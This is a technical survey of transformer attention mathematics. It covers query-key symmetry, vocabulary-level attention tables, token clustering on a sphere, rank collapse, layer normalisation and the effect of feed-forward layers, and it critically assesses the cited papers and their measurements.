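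They also predict that next-token training gives $M$ a few columns of unusually large norm. Column $k$ multiplies entry $k$ of the attended token's vector, so large columns let a few entries of that vector dominate the scores. A directionality score compares the outlying rows and columns, and reaches −1 if only columns are outliers. The proof of this prediction is weak because its last step gives the row norms the larger spread, which by the paper's own lemma would make large rows more likely than large columns, so support for the prediction has to come from the measurements.

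These cover dozens of published models. The values below are medians across each model's layers.

| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Bidirectional | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | Bidirectional | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | Bidirectional | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | Bidirectional | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | Next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Next token | 0.17 | −0.15 |
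| LLaMA3.1-405B | Next token | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | Next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Bidirectional models are usually more symmetric than next-token models, but Saponati and colleagues overstate the pattern when they call it consistent across all models. ModernBERT scores slightly below DistilGPT2, a next-token model that scores 0.19, and BERT-tiny has the most extreme column dominance of any language model they list. No next-token model has a negative median symmetry score, so in a typical layer the skew part is no larger than the symmetric part.

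A better comparison comes from models trained for the study, with the same 12-layer design and the same text for both tasks. Both scores started at about zero. During training, the bidirectional models became more symmetric, especially in their later layers, while some middle layers of the next-token models became strongly skew-symmetric. The untrained matrices had neither structure, so training must have formed both.

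All these scores are computed for a whole layer from the sum of its heads' matrices, but each head uses only its own matrix. If one head had the example matrix and another had its transpose, each would score 1/3, but their sum would be perfectly symmetric. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) instead splits each head's matrix into a mutual part and a directed part. The paper aims to reduce hallucinations in models that process images and text, and the split helps to identify which part they come from.

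Saponati and colleagues then initialized bidirectional models with equal query and key weights, which makes $M$ symmetric. On Wikipedia, this lowered the final loss of a 4-layer model from 0.984 to 0.812, and the model reached the ordinary model's final loss in 73% fewer epochs. With 12 layers, it lowered the final loss only from 0.256 to 0.247, and the model needed 20% fewer epochs to match the ordinary one. The gains on a large web dataset were similar, but on a small set of online comments the 12-layer model ended slightly worse, at 1.430 against 1.419. The matrices lost some symmetry during training but stayed more symmetric than those in ordinarily initialized models.

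Starting with equal query and key weights also makes $M$ positive semidefinite, so no token initially has a negative score for itself. The benefit may come from this property rather than from symmetry. Starting with a symmetric matrix that has both positive and negative eigenvalues would distinguish between the two explanations, but the reported comparison does not include this case.

### A graph over the vocabulary

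The first of the two vocabulary tables that Elhage and colleagues calculate for each head is $W_E^\top MW_E$, where the columns of $W_E$ are the token embeddings. Its entry in row $a$, column $b$ is the score of $b$ for $a$. Add a third token C with the embedding $(1,1)$ to the earlier example:

| Attending token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 |

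This is the adjacency matrix of a weighted directed graph, with an edge of 3 from A to C and an edge of 1 from C to A. The embedding of C is the sum of the other two embeddings, so the last row is the sum of the first two, and the edges in that row depend on the other two rows. Similarly, a head of size 64 produces a table of pre-softmax scores with rank at most 64, even for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. In a low-rank table, every token can still score highest with itself, for example if all the vectors have the same length and point in different directions.

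The second table, $W_UW_{OV}W_E$, uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts a vector into scores for the next token. Each entry gives the effect of attending to one token on the score of one possible next token. In models with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, Elhage and colleagues found that the largest entries of the two tables often combined into sensible phrases. For example, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind". If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", it must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the first table links the attended token only to the current token and the second links it only to the next token. Neither table can represent a relation among all three.

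Most of these heads copied, which means that attending to a token raised that token's own score. Elhage and colleagues detected this from the eigenvalues of the output-value table. A positive eigenvalue identifies a combination of tokens that raises its own scores. Random weights give about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but 10 of the 12 heads in one model had mostly positive ones. They caution that the sign is strong evidence rather than proof. The matrix

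$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&3\\-2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first token lowers its own score by 1.

Other researchers extended the method beyond attention. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that Millidge and Black (2022) and Dar and colleagues, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2023), related directions in weight matrices to vocabulary tokens.

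A fixed vocabulary graph could still produce different attention in different texts, because each text selects only some of its nodes. Mehta (2025), in *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection*, illustrates this with an invented table of how often words occur together. In "river bank flooded", 57% of the attention from "bank" goes to "river" and 43% to "flooded". In "bank loan", all of it goes to "loan". Mehta divides by the row total instead of applying a softmax, and does not compare the table with trained weights.

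Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive such tables from the training process. They analyse models without feed-forward layers in which every vocabulary token has its own dimension, so $M$ is itself a table over the vocabulary. Early in training, three statistics of the text determine the weights. The first measures how often one token directly follows another, compared with an even spread over the vocabulary:

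$$\bar B_{ij}=P(i)\,P(j\mid i)-\frac{P(i)}{|V|},$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$ and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The second, $\bar B^\top\bar B$, links tokens that tend to follow the same words, as "car" and "truck" do. This is a similarity in the strict sense, since it has the form of a matrix's transpose times the matrix. The third records which tokens appear anywhere earlier in the text, and it has a direction.

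The output matrix learns the first statistic to leading order, while the query-key matrix learns a combination of all three. The query-key matrix also develops later, because its leading term grows with the fourth power of the learning rate, while the output matrix's grows with the first. So attention scores in this model mix similarity with word order from the start. Im and colleagues report that weights trained on natural text closely match the formulas, even beyond the early phase that the proof covers. But their model has no low-rank heads, so the match does not show that an ordinary head can hold the same table.

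### Positions, normalisation and later layers

A table over the vocabulary leaves out the distance between tokens. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. As O'Desky points out, such a head has a different bilinear form at each distance. Suppose the query and key weights of a two-dimensional head are both the identity matrix. At distance 0 the head's matrix is symmetric, but at a distance that gives a rotation by $\varphi$, its symmetry score is $\cos 2\varphi$, which is 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees. A symmetry score calculated from the weights alone therefore describes such a head only at distance 0. Other encodings keep $M$ the same at every distance and add separate position terms to the attention score.

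Layer normalisation also affects the symmetry score, because its learned scale changes the effective matrix. If the scale is 1 for the first coordinate and 3 for the second, the example matrix becomes $\begin{pmatrix}1&6\\0&9\end{pmatrix}$ and its score rises from 0.33 to 0.69. A perfectly symmetric matrix would stay symmetric, but intermediate scores depend on whether the researcher includes this scale.

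From the second layer on, heads read vectors that earlier layers have changed, so the embeddings alone no longer determine the scores. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In "Harry Potter … Harry", it attends from the second "Harry" to "Potter". It can do this because a first-layer head has already copied information about "Harry" into the vector for "Potter". The induction head still matches similar tokens, but it compares the current token with the token before the one it attends to, so comparing the raw embeddings of "Harry" and "Potter" would not reveal the match.

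*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) deals with this by adding rows and columns for the vectors that the first head writes, alongside those for tokens and positions. This makes the weights of a small two-layer model readable. The approach works because attention is linear when its weights are frozen. Feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so in an ordinary transformer no fixed table over the vocabulary can give all the scores of a later head.

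## When does attention alone pull tokens into clusters?

Attention pulls tokens together when a head copies roughly what it reads, since each token then moves towards a weighted average of the others. Several theorems show that, if the weights also stay the same at every depth, almost every starting arrangement ends in a single cluster. Before that, a few separate clusters can last for an extremely long time, and a model with a few dozen layers may never get past this stage. Trained heads violate most of the theorems' assumptions, so the clusters in trained models may have other causes.

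### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Rigollet (2025) treats the layers of a transformer as steps in time and the tokens as interacting particles, each with a velocity that depends on the positions of all the others. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, simplify this picture enough to prove theorems about it. They keep a single attention head and drop the feed-forward layers. All depths share one set of weights, and continuous time replaces the sequence of layers. Normalisation keeps every token vector at length 1, so the tokens move on a sphere:

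$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^nA_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j\Big),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^ne^{\beta x_i^\top W_{QK}x_k}}.$$

The projection $P_x(y)=y-(x^\top y)\,x$ removes the part of $y$ that lies along $x$, so a token turns without changing length. There is no causal mask yet, so every token attends to all $n$ tokens. Most of the theorems assume that $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are both the identity matrix. The attention weights then depend only on the angles between tokens, and a larger $\beta$ concentrates the weights on the nearest tokens. The same rule applies at all times, so the system is autonomous and "attractor" has its textbook meaning here.

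### Two tokens worked through

Take two tokens at an angle $\theta$, with identity weights. Each gives the other the attention weight $1/(1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)})$, and after the projection the pull has length $\sin\theta$ times this weight. Both tokens move, so the angle between them changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac{2\sin\theta}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}}.$$

The angle shrinks towards 0 from every start except exactly 180 degrees, which is an unstable fixed point. How long this takes depends heavily on $\beta$:

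| $\beta$ | Speed at 90° (radians per unit time) | Time from 90° to 60° | Time from 60° to 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.00025 | 455 | 10 |

At $\beta=9$, two perpendicular tokens barely attend to each other. They stay nearly perpendicular for hundreds of time units and then merge suddenly. If one layer counts as one unit of time, the angle between them changes by less than two degrees over 100 layers, so they would appear to be at rest. The same equation describes two equally large groups, each made up of identical tokens, because the group sizes cancel in the softmax.

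### An energy, and one final cluster

With identity weights, the quantity

$$E=\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_{i,j}e^{\beta x_i^\top x_j}$$

never falls as the tokens move, so $-E$ is an energy function. Its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is the attention output multiplied by the softmax denominator $Z_i$. Since $Z_i$ is positive, dividing by it changes a token's speed but not its direction, and $E$ rises at the rate $\sum_iZ_i\|dx_i/dt\|^2$. The Energy Transformer needed an extra sum in its update because its energy takes a logarithm for each token before adding. Without the logarithm, that extra sum equals the ordinary attention sum.

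Geshkovski and colleagues show that the same argument works whenever $W_{QK}$ is symmetric and equal to $W_{OV}$. Saponati and colleagues found that next-token training does not produce symmetric query-key matrices, so heads in most current language models are unlikely to have this energy.

In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement of tokens converges to a single cluster, for any $\beta$ and any number $n$ of tokens. The proof shows that the tokens must approach a fixed point and that almost no starting arrangement ends at a saddle. The energy is largest when all tokens coincide, and it has no other local maxima. On a circle, the proofs cover $\beta\le1$ and $\beta$ above a constant times $n^2$, but the range between is open.

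Another theorem in the paper requires $W_{OV}$ to be the identity but allows any query-key matrix and doesn't need an energy function. If all tokens start in the same open hemisphere, they converge exponentially fast to one point. The token furthest behind in the direction of the hemisphere's centre can't fall further back, because all the tokens that pull on it are at least as far forward. Tokens placed at random always share a hemisphere if there are no more of them than dimensions. With twice as many tokens as dimensions, the probability is one half, and for much longer texts it is close to zero. The guaranteed rate of convergence becomes exponentially small as $\beta$ grows.

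### Clusters that last a long time

The two-token example suggests that several clusters could persist at large $\beta$. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove this for tokens that start in well-separated groups. Each group lies in a small cap of the sphere, where every token has an inner product of at least $1-\varepsilon$ with the cap's centre. Let $\alpha$ be the largest inner product between points in different caps, after doubling $\varepsilon$ to leave a margin. The theorem requires

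$$1-\alpha-8\varepsilon>\frac1\beta\log\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon},$$

and then guarantees that the tokens stay in the enlarged caps for a time of at least $\frac{\varepsilon}{n}e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}$. During most of this time, the tokens within each cap are exponentially close together. These clusters are metastable rather than attractors, since they can eventually merge.

The condition is strict, requiring $\beta$ above about 23 for 500 tokens in clusters with perpendicular centres. Clusters seem to persist in more cases than the condition covers. In a simulation of five tokens on a circle with $\beta=4$, two groups formed by time 9 and lasted until about time 356. No arrangement of five tokens meets the condition at that $\beta$, because $1-\alpha$ would have to exceed 2.09 and can't be larger than 2. For some carefully chosen starting positions on a circle, the paper also proves that the energy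 approaches a staircase as $\beta$ grows, staying level while the clusters persist and jumping when two of them merge.

The metastability theorem starts with tokens that are already grouped, so it doesn't explain how the groups form. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, note that Bruno and colleagues (2024) proved that loose clusters form when tokens start out nearly uniformly distributed. Those clusters are not tight enough for the theorem to apply.

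### With a causal mask, early tokens become centres

To model a causal mask, Karagodin and colleagues let the sums in the equation run only up to token $i$, so the first token attends only to itself. If $W_{OV}$ is the identity, the projection removes the first token's entire attention output, and that token never moves. They prove that in this case, all later tokens converge to the first token's position from almost every starting configuration, whatever the query-key matrix and $\beta$.

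The masked system is not a gradient flow, so the energy argument does not apply. But the mask lets the proof treat tokens one at a time, and the proof needs only smooth, positive attention weights. The result is therefore much less sensitive to $W_{QK}$ than the energy-based theorem for unmasked attention. It concerns where tokens end up rather than how much attention they receive, so it does not explain attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content.

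If a model reached this final state, its token vectors would record only the first token of the text. The earlier stages are more useful. In a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle with $\beta=64$, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and stayed almost still until at least time 500.

Karagodin and colleagues predict where such clusters form by comparing tokens to cars that park one after another and need a minimum gap. They take the tokens in text order and count each one as a centre if it is further than some distance $\delta$ from every earlier centre. Suppose five tokens lie at 0, 10, 90, 80 and 200 degrees, in that order, and $\delta$ is about 29 degrees. The first, third and fifth become centres, while the second and fourth are each within $\delta$ of an earlier centre. If the third and fourth tokens swapped places, the one at 80 degrees would become a centre instead of the one at 90.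 The evidence for this rule is mainly numerical. Some centres drift and merge, and a stricter rule that selects only nearly stationary centres misses some clusters.

### What other value matrices do

The identity is a special choice of $W_{OV}$ because it gives a token no preferred direction. With a general matrix, a token that attends only to itself turns towards the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue has the largest real part. *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect without a mask or normalisation. Token vectors can then grow without limit, so the theorems describe the rescaled vectors $z_i=e^{-tW_{OV}}x_i$ to remove the growth that $W_{OV}$ would cause by itself.

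| Output-value matrix | Condition on $W_{QK}$ | Where the rescaled tokens go |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Positive definite | The surface of a convex polytope, or the origin |
| Eigenvalue of largest modulus is real, positive and simple | Positive along that eigenvector | At most three parallel hyperplanes |
| A positive multiple of the identity on one subspace, with smaller eigenvalues elsewhere | Positive definite | A polytope surface or the origin within that subspace, with no restriction in the other directions |
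| Minus the identity | Identity | The origin, even without rescaling |

In the first case, the theorem proves only convergence to the polytope's surface or the origin. The corners listed in the paper's summary come from simulations. In the second case, "cluster" has a weak meaning, since tokens on the same hyperplane agree in one coordinate but may differ in all the others. These proofs don't use the energy $E$. The polytope appears because the region spanned by the rescaled tokens can only shrink.

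Trained heads of the usual size can't meet the positive-definite condition. O'Desky proved that the symmetric part of almost every such query-key matrix has as many negative as positive eigenvalues. The hyperplane theorem requires much less. In ALBERT XLarge v2, whose layers all share the same weights, two of the 16 heads satisfy its assumptions, though others do not. About 14% of random matrices of size 128 also meet the eigenvalue condition, so these two heads do not show that training favours it.

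Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that, with a causal mask, tokens on the sphere form two clusters at opposite ends of the top eigenvector if $W_{OV}$ has distinct positive eigenvalues. They expect loose clouds instead if the top eigenvalue is negative, as it is in some of ALBERT's heads. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) partly prove the conjecture and let the weights change with depth.

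Nguyen and colleagues' main theorem assumes that all tokens except the last have already converged to one of the two ends. Under that assumption, the last token returns arbitrarily close to these ends again and again, except on a single trajectory. This is weaker than convergence, so it does not establish the assumption needed to apply the theorem to the next token. The theorem also requires a symmetric $W_{OV}$ with fixed eigenvectors, a special block structure in $W_{QK}$, and weights that settle to a limit. They acknowledge that trained transformers are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. They also give an example with a negative top eigenvalue in which a range of starting points converges to points other than the two ends.

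### Position encodings and tokens that shrink

*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) looks for broader conditions, again without normalisation. It assumes that $W_{OV}$ is invertible and defines $A=W_{QK}W_{OV}^{-1}$ (not the attention matrix). If $A$ is symmetric and negative definite, the distances between tokens, measured with $A$, never increase. If $W_{QK}$ is also positive definite, every token shrinks to zero. The simplest example is $W_{QK}=I$ and $W_{OV}=-I$, where attention subtracts from each token a weighted average of the tokens it attends to.

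On the sphere, these same weights push tokens apart, because normalisation prevents them from shrinking. Without normalisation, tokens that grow without limit can still line up in a few directions, and normalising them would turn those directions into clusters. So a theorem about distances between unnormalised tokens doesn't automatically apply to a normalised model.

Pham and colleagues find that absolute position encoding has little effect on whether tokens shrink or grow, and that rotary encoding makes growth more likely. In its original form, absolute encoding adds a position vector to each embedding before the first layer, so it only changes where the tokens start. Rotary encoding changes the attention scores at every layer.

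They also trained 24-layer language models with constraints that forced the matrices into one case or the other. With layer normalisation and the feed-forward layers removed, the token vectors shrank or grew as predicted. The vectors also grew in an ordinary trained GPT-2 after the same removals. In the constrained models, shrinking was associated with worse performance. These experiments support the theory for attention in isolation, but removing most of a trained network's other parts gives its attention layers inputs that did not occur in training.

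### Clusters in complete trained models

Other researchers had already seen token vectors become nearly alike in trained transformers, an effect known as over-smoothing or rank collapse. In *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski and colleagues looked for clusters by feeding ALBERT XLarge v2 one paragraph from Wikipedia and plotting the inner products between all pairs of token vectors. More and more pairs approached 1 over the model's 24 layers, and the effect grew stronger when they ran the shared block 48 times. The plot covers only one text, and it can't show that attention caused the clustering because ALBERT has several heads and a feed-forward layer.

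A LessWrong post, *transformers resist their own architecture*, compares trained weights with random weights of the same overall size. It has not been peer reviewed, and its authors mark parts of the text as machine-generated. In GPT-2 Large with random weights, most pairs of tokens had an inner product above 0.9 by layer 5. With trained weights, the tokens stayed much further apart. The energy $E$ with $\beta=1$ rose steadily in the random model but fell through most layers of the trained one, the opposite of what the identity-weight theory predicts.

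In the same experiments, ALBERT models with random weights collapsed almost immediately. The trained base version, which has 12 layers, collapsed at around layer 20 when the experimenters kept applying its block. They conclude that the architecture drives tokens together and that training counteracts this. The difference between trained and random weights supports the claim about training for the models they tested. The claim about the architecture does not follow from the clustering theorems, because random value matrices are not close to the identity and the models include feed-forward layers.

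The post also reports about 50 clusters containing roughly half of the tokens in the trained models. But its method treats any two nearby tokens as a cluster and finds clusters in the random models too, so the count is not good evidence of metastability.

Nguyen and colleagues instead cite earlier fine-tuning experiments with GPT-3. Adapting only the value matrices gave 73.0% accuracy on a database-query task, compared with 70.4% for the query matrices and 70.0% for the key matrices. On a second task, adapting either the value or the query matrices alone gave 91.0%. The first result suggests that value matrices are useful to adjust, but it does not show where tokens move.

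### Constant weights and infinite depth

The papers justify constant weights partly as a mathematical convenience and partly by citing ALBERT, which shares its weights across layers. The assumption is false for most other models, and changes in the value matrix can reverse the conclusion. If $W_{OV}$ is the identity for one unit of time and minus the identity for the next, while $W_{QK}$ stays the same, the second period exactly undoes the first, and the tokens never merge however often the cycle repeats. Changes in $W_{QK}$ seem less serious, as Karagodin and colleagues suggest that their single-cluster theorem might still hold under them, though they have not proved it.

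A single head's $W_{OV}$ can't be the identity, because its rank is at most the head size, which is usually much smaller than the residual stream's dimension. Several heads together could come closer, but there are no theorems yet for multiple heads. The treatment of normalisation is easier to justify for ALBERT, whose learned scale is nearly a multiple of the identity, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of only 0.008 across entries. Continuous time is also a fairly mild assumption, and Geshkovski and colleagues state in both 2023 papers that their methods extend to discrete layers.

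The assumption of infinite depth is harder to defend, and researchers studying metastability partly concede this by focusing on the long intermediate stage. Even in that stage, the number of layers per unit of time depends on the size of the weights, because doubling $W_{OV}$ makes the tokens move twice as fast.

Clustering also depends on where the model normalises. The equation on the sphere suits models that normalise after each addition to the residual stream. In models that normalise only the copy that enters a layer, the same attention output turns the stream by a smaller angle as the stream gets longer. With identity weights and a starting length of 1, the length after $t$ layers is at most about $1+t$. For the two perpendicular tokens at $\beta=9$, the length stays very close to this limit, so 100 layers amount to only $\ln 101\approx4.6$ units of time on the sphere. The angle between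 the tokens takes 455 units to fall to 60 degrees. At $\beta=1$, the tokens would still come within 10 degrees of each other after at most about 17 layers.

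## What do the feed-forward layers do to the clustering?

Feed-forward layers can push tokens apart or pull them together, depending on their weights. In the trained models researchers have measured, the layers often restore some of the variety among tokens that attention removes. One hypothesis is that they also create basins of attraction. Such basins are mathematically possible, but researchers have not yet shown that trained layers have them.

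### Keys, values and basins

Leaving out normalisation, we can write a feed-forward layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$\Phi(x)=\sum_p\phi(k_p^\top x)\,w_p,$$

where $k_p$ is row $p$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $w_p$ is column $p$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. Each neuron compares the token's vector with its key $k_p$ and adds a multiple of its value $w_p$ to the stream. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's original authors already pointed out this reading in 2017. The formula resembles attention over a fixed list of stored items. But there is no softmax, so a strong match doesn't suppress the weaker ones.

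Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied the keys and values of a 16-layer language model. Graduate students read the 25 text fragments that most activated each of 160 keys, and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the fragments often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", and in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. The values in the upper layers tended to favour a plausible next token. A value's top token matched the actual continuation of its key's strongest fragment in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later compared feed-forward neurons like these with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into readable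 features.

A typical text activated 10–50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction. The layer therefore blends many memories and rarely retrieves just one.

Such a memory need not have attractors. Suppose a token vector of length 1 is at an angle $\theta$ to the key of a single neuron, whose activation function $\phi$ is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If the neuron's value equals its key, the angle changes at the rate $-\sin\theta\cos\theta$, and the token turns towards the key from any angle below 90 degrees. If the value is perpendicular to the key, the rate is $\cos^2\theta$. The token then turns away from the key towards the value, and the neuron's output falls to zero as the token approaches the value. The second case is closer to what Geva and colleagues describe, where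 a key detects the text so far and its value raises the probability of particular next tokens.

In *Is this consistent with the interpretation of self-attention as approximating (large) steps*, a LessWrong commenter proposed that feed-forward layers create small basins of attraction. Attention weights carry little information about what the attended vectors contain, so the copied vectors include noise that a basin could remove. Basins would also explain how descriptions of Einstein's hair and of his theory can lead to the same name. To find which part of the network does the compression, the commenter suggested measuring how sensitive the output is to the input, with and without part of the network frozen. The discussion was about *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs*, which found regions where small changes barely affect a trained model's output. Such regions fit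 the hypothesis, but other parts of the network could also produce them.

### How fast attention alone collapses

If every token has the same vector, the matrix with those vectors as its rows has rank one, which is why researchers speak of rank collapse. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how quickly this happens in a network that consists only of attention layers. Each layer in their network replaces the token vectors with its output instead of adding to them. Let $r_\ell$ be the size of what remains at layer $\ell$ after subtracting the best-fitting common vector from every token. For a single head,

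$$r_{\ell+1}\le c\,r_\ell^3,$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the head's weights. With $c=1$, a remainder of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125, then 0.002, then less than $10^{-8}$. From a start of 2 the bound grows, so it guarantees collapse only when the tokens are already fairly similar. In their experiments, collapse occurred well outside the guaranteed range.

The cube arises because similar tokens attend in similar ways. Their attention patterns differ by order $r^2$, and the layer multiplies these differences by differences between vectors, which are of order $r$, giving $r^3$. This argument holds only without a causal mask, because with one, two tokens with equal scores still average over different sets of earlier tokens. For example, if the value matrix is the identity, the first of two tokens stays in place and the second moves halfway towards it, so the gap only halves at each layer.

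Dong and colleagues proved that with skip connections, the additions that form the residual stream, some weights preserve the differences between tokens at any depth. Their example sets the value matrices to zero, so attention adds nothing. But skip connections do not prevent collapse for all weights. The attention-only theorems in the previous section include them, and the tokens still merge when $W_{OV}$ is the identity.

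*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) calculates how strong the skip connections must be in a network with random initial weights. If the query and key weights are small, attention is nearly uniform and the tokens tend to collapse. If they are too large, each token attends almost entirely to very few others, which also hinders training. Small initial weights with strong skip connections avoid both problems, and deeper networks need stronger connections.

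Feed-forward layers have a less certain effect in Dong and colleagues' theory. Adding them multiplies $c$ by their Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. This weakens the upper bound on the remainder but doesn't prove that collapse slows down. A feed-forward layer applies the same function to every token, so it can magnify a small difference but can't separate two identical vectors.

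When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the token vectors collapsed rapidly, and the feed-forward layers did not visibly slow the collapse. They caution that without skip connections, the feed-forward layers received inputs unlike those in training. In a small model they trained to trace two arcs of a circle, adding either feed-forward layers or skip connections stopped the collapse or slowed it drastically.

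### The dispute over layer normalisation

Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation plays no role, because it cannot raise the rank of the token matrix. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph*, argued that it plays a key role. The two papers measure different things, which can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, the vectors $(10,11)$ and $(11,10)$ are about 5 degrees apart. Layer normalisation turns them into $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which point in opposite directions even though the rank has fallen from two to one.

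Shi and colleagues measure the distance $d_\ell$ between the token matrix and the nearest matrix whose rows are all equal. They prove that

$$d_{\ell+1}\le \frac{(1+s^2)(1+\sqrt\lambda\,hs)}{\sigma_1\sigma_2}\,d_\ell.$$

Here $h$ is the number of heads, $s$ is the largest singular value of any weight matrix, and $\lambda$ is an upper limit on how much of the differences between tokens remains after the averaging. $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the smallest standard deviations by which the block's two normalisations divide. If $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ is large enough, the fraction is below 1 and the tokens must approach each other.

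Shi and colleagues tested the condition by ignoring $s$ and checking only whether $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ exceeded 1 in the last layer. The product exceeded 1 for all the examples in one dataset and for some in two others. But with 12 heads, $s=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the condition requires a product above 8.75. The test therefore doesn't show that the theorem applies to BERT, although tokens may converge even when the condition fails.

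### Similarity in trained models

The same paper measured similarity directly in 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, using short biographies from Wikipedia. The token vectors started out different and became very similar by the last layer, where the average cosine between two tokens exceeded 0.9 in RoBERTa and ALBERT. In an ALBERT model trained to recognise paraphrases, similarity and error rate were both lowest at layer 10, and both were higher in the last two layers. This is a correlation in one model, so it does not show that similarity caused the errors.

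High similarity also doesn't always mean that information has been lost. The two vectors in the normalisation example have a cosine similarity of 0.995 because they share a large component, yet normalisation separates them completely. Whether a model can still distinguish its tokens therefore has to be judged from the input to the next layer.

Shi and colleagues compare this effect with graph neural networks, where repeated averaging over the same edges makes all nodes alike. BERT's attention weights were nearly the same across its last eight layers. Making those layers share one set of attention weights for each text lowered the average score on a group of language tests only from 83.8 to 83.4. Sharing across all 12 layers lowered it to 80.9. The upper layers are therefore closer to repeated averaging than one would expect from their separate weights, though their value matrices and feed-forward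 layers still differ.

### When feed-forward layers create clusters

Two theoretical papers from 2026 add feed-forward layers to the model of tokens on a sphere. Such a layer moves each token according to that token's position alone. Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026), in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, show that this movement can overcome attention. The attention output is a weighted average of the vectors $W_{OV}x_j$, so its length can't exceed $\|W_{OV}\|$, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens a vector. They construct a feed-forward layer that pulls tokens towards a chosen point with more than this strength. It brings almost every starting arrangement into a small region around the point and keeps it there, whatever the attention weights.

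A single neuron is enough, but it needs a specially designed activation function instead of a ReLU. More elaborate layers can direct the tokens to several clusters. The threshold is necessary in at least one case. If $W_{OV}$ rotates every vector by 90 degrees, attention pushes a merged cluster sideways with strength 1, and a feed-forward layer weaker than that cannot hold the cluster in place.

For trained models, Maranzatto and colleagues compared the strongest turning pull of each feed-forward layer with an upper bound on the attention output. The pull exceeded the bound in several early layers of nanoGPT, and in a few middle layers and near the end of Pythia-410M. In TinyLlama, it was small in most layers and came close to the bound in the last layer. These pulls are maxima over the whole sphere, including directions that real tokens may never take. The team also mentions further experiments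 in which feed-forward layers dominated only in small regions.

Feed-forward layers can also create clusters where attention alone would spread tokens out. Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, study the limit of infinitely many tokens. If $W_{OV}$ is minus the identity, attention pushes tokens apart, and the lowest-energy state spreads them evenly over the sphere. For tokens on a circle, they prove that once a feed-forward layer with ReLU neurons is added, every stationary state consists of finitely many points, except for special choices of the weights. The results are weaker in higher dimensions, but stationary states still consist of separate points for most weights.

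The repulsion limits how far these clusters can merge. In a stable state on the circle with large $\beta$, any group of two or more points within $1/(2\sqrt\beta)$ radians of each other holds at most about 57% of the tokens. The proofs require each neuron's value to be a multiple of its key, which gives the system an energy. Trained layers don't have this constraint, and the patterns Geva and colleagues found suggest that keys and values often serve different functions.

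### Turning a vector and rescaling it

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, connect this theory with measurements in six language models. They write a token's vector as $x=ru$, with length $r$ and direction $u$. If $F$ is the combined output of the attention and feed-forward layers, then in continuous time

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=u^\top F,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=\frac1r\,P_uF,$$

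where $P_u$ removes the part along $u$, as before. The part of $F$ along $u$ rescales the vector, and the perpendicular part turns it.

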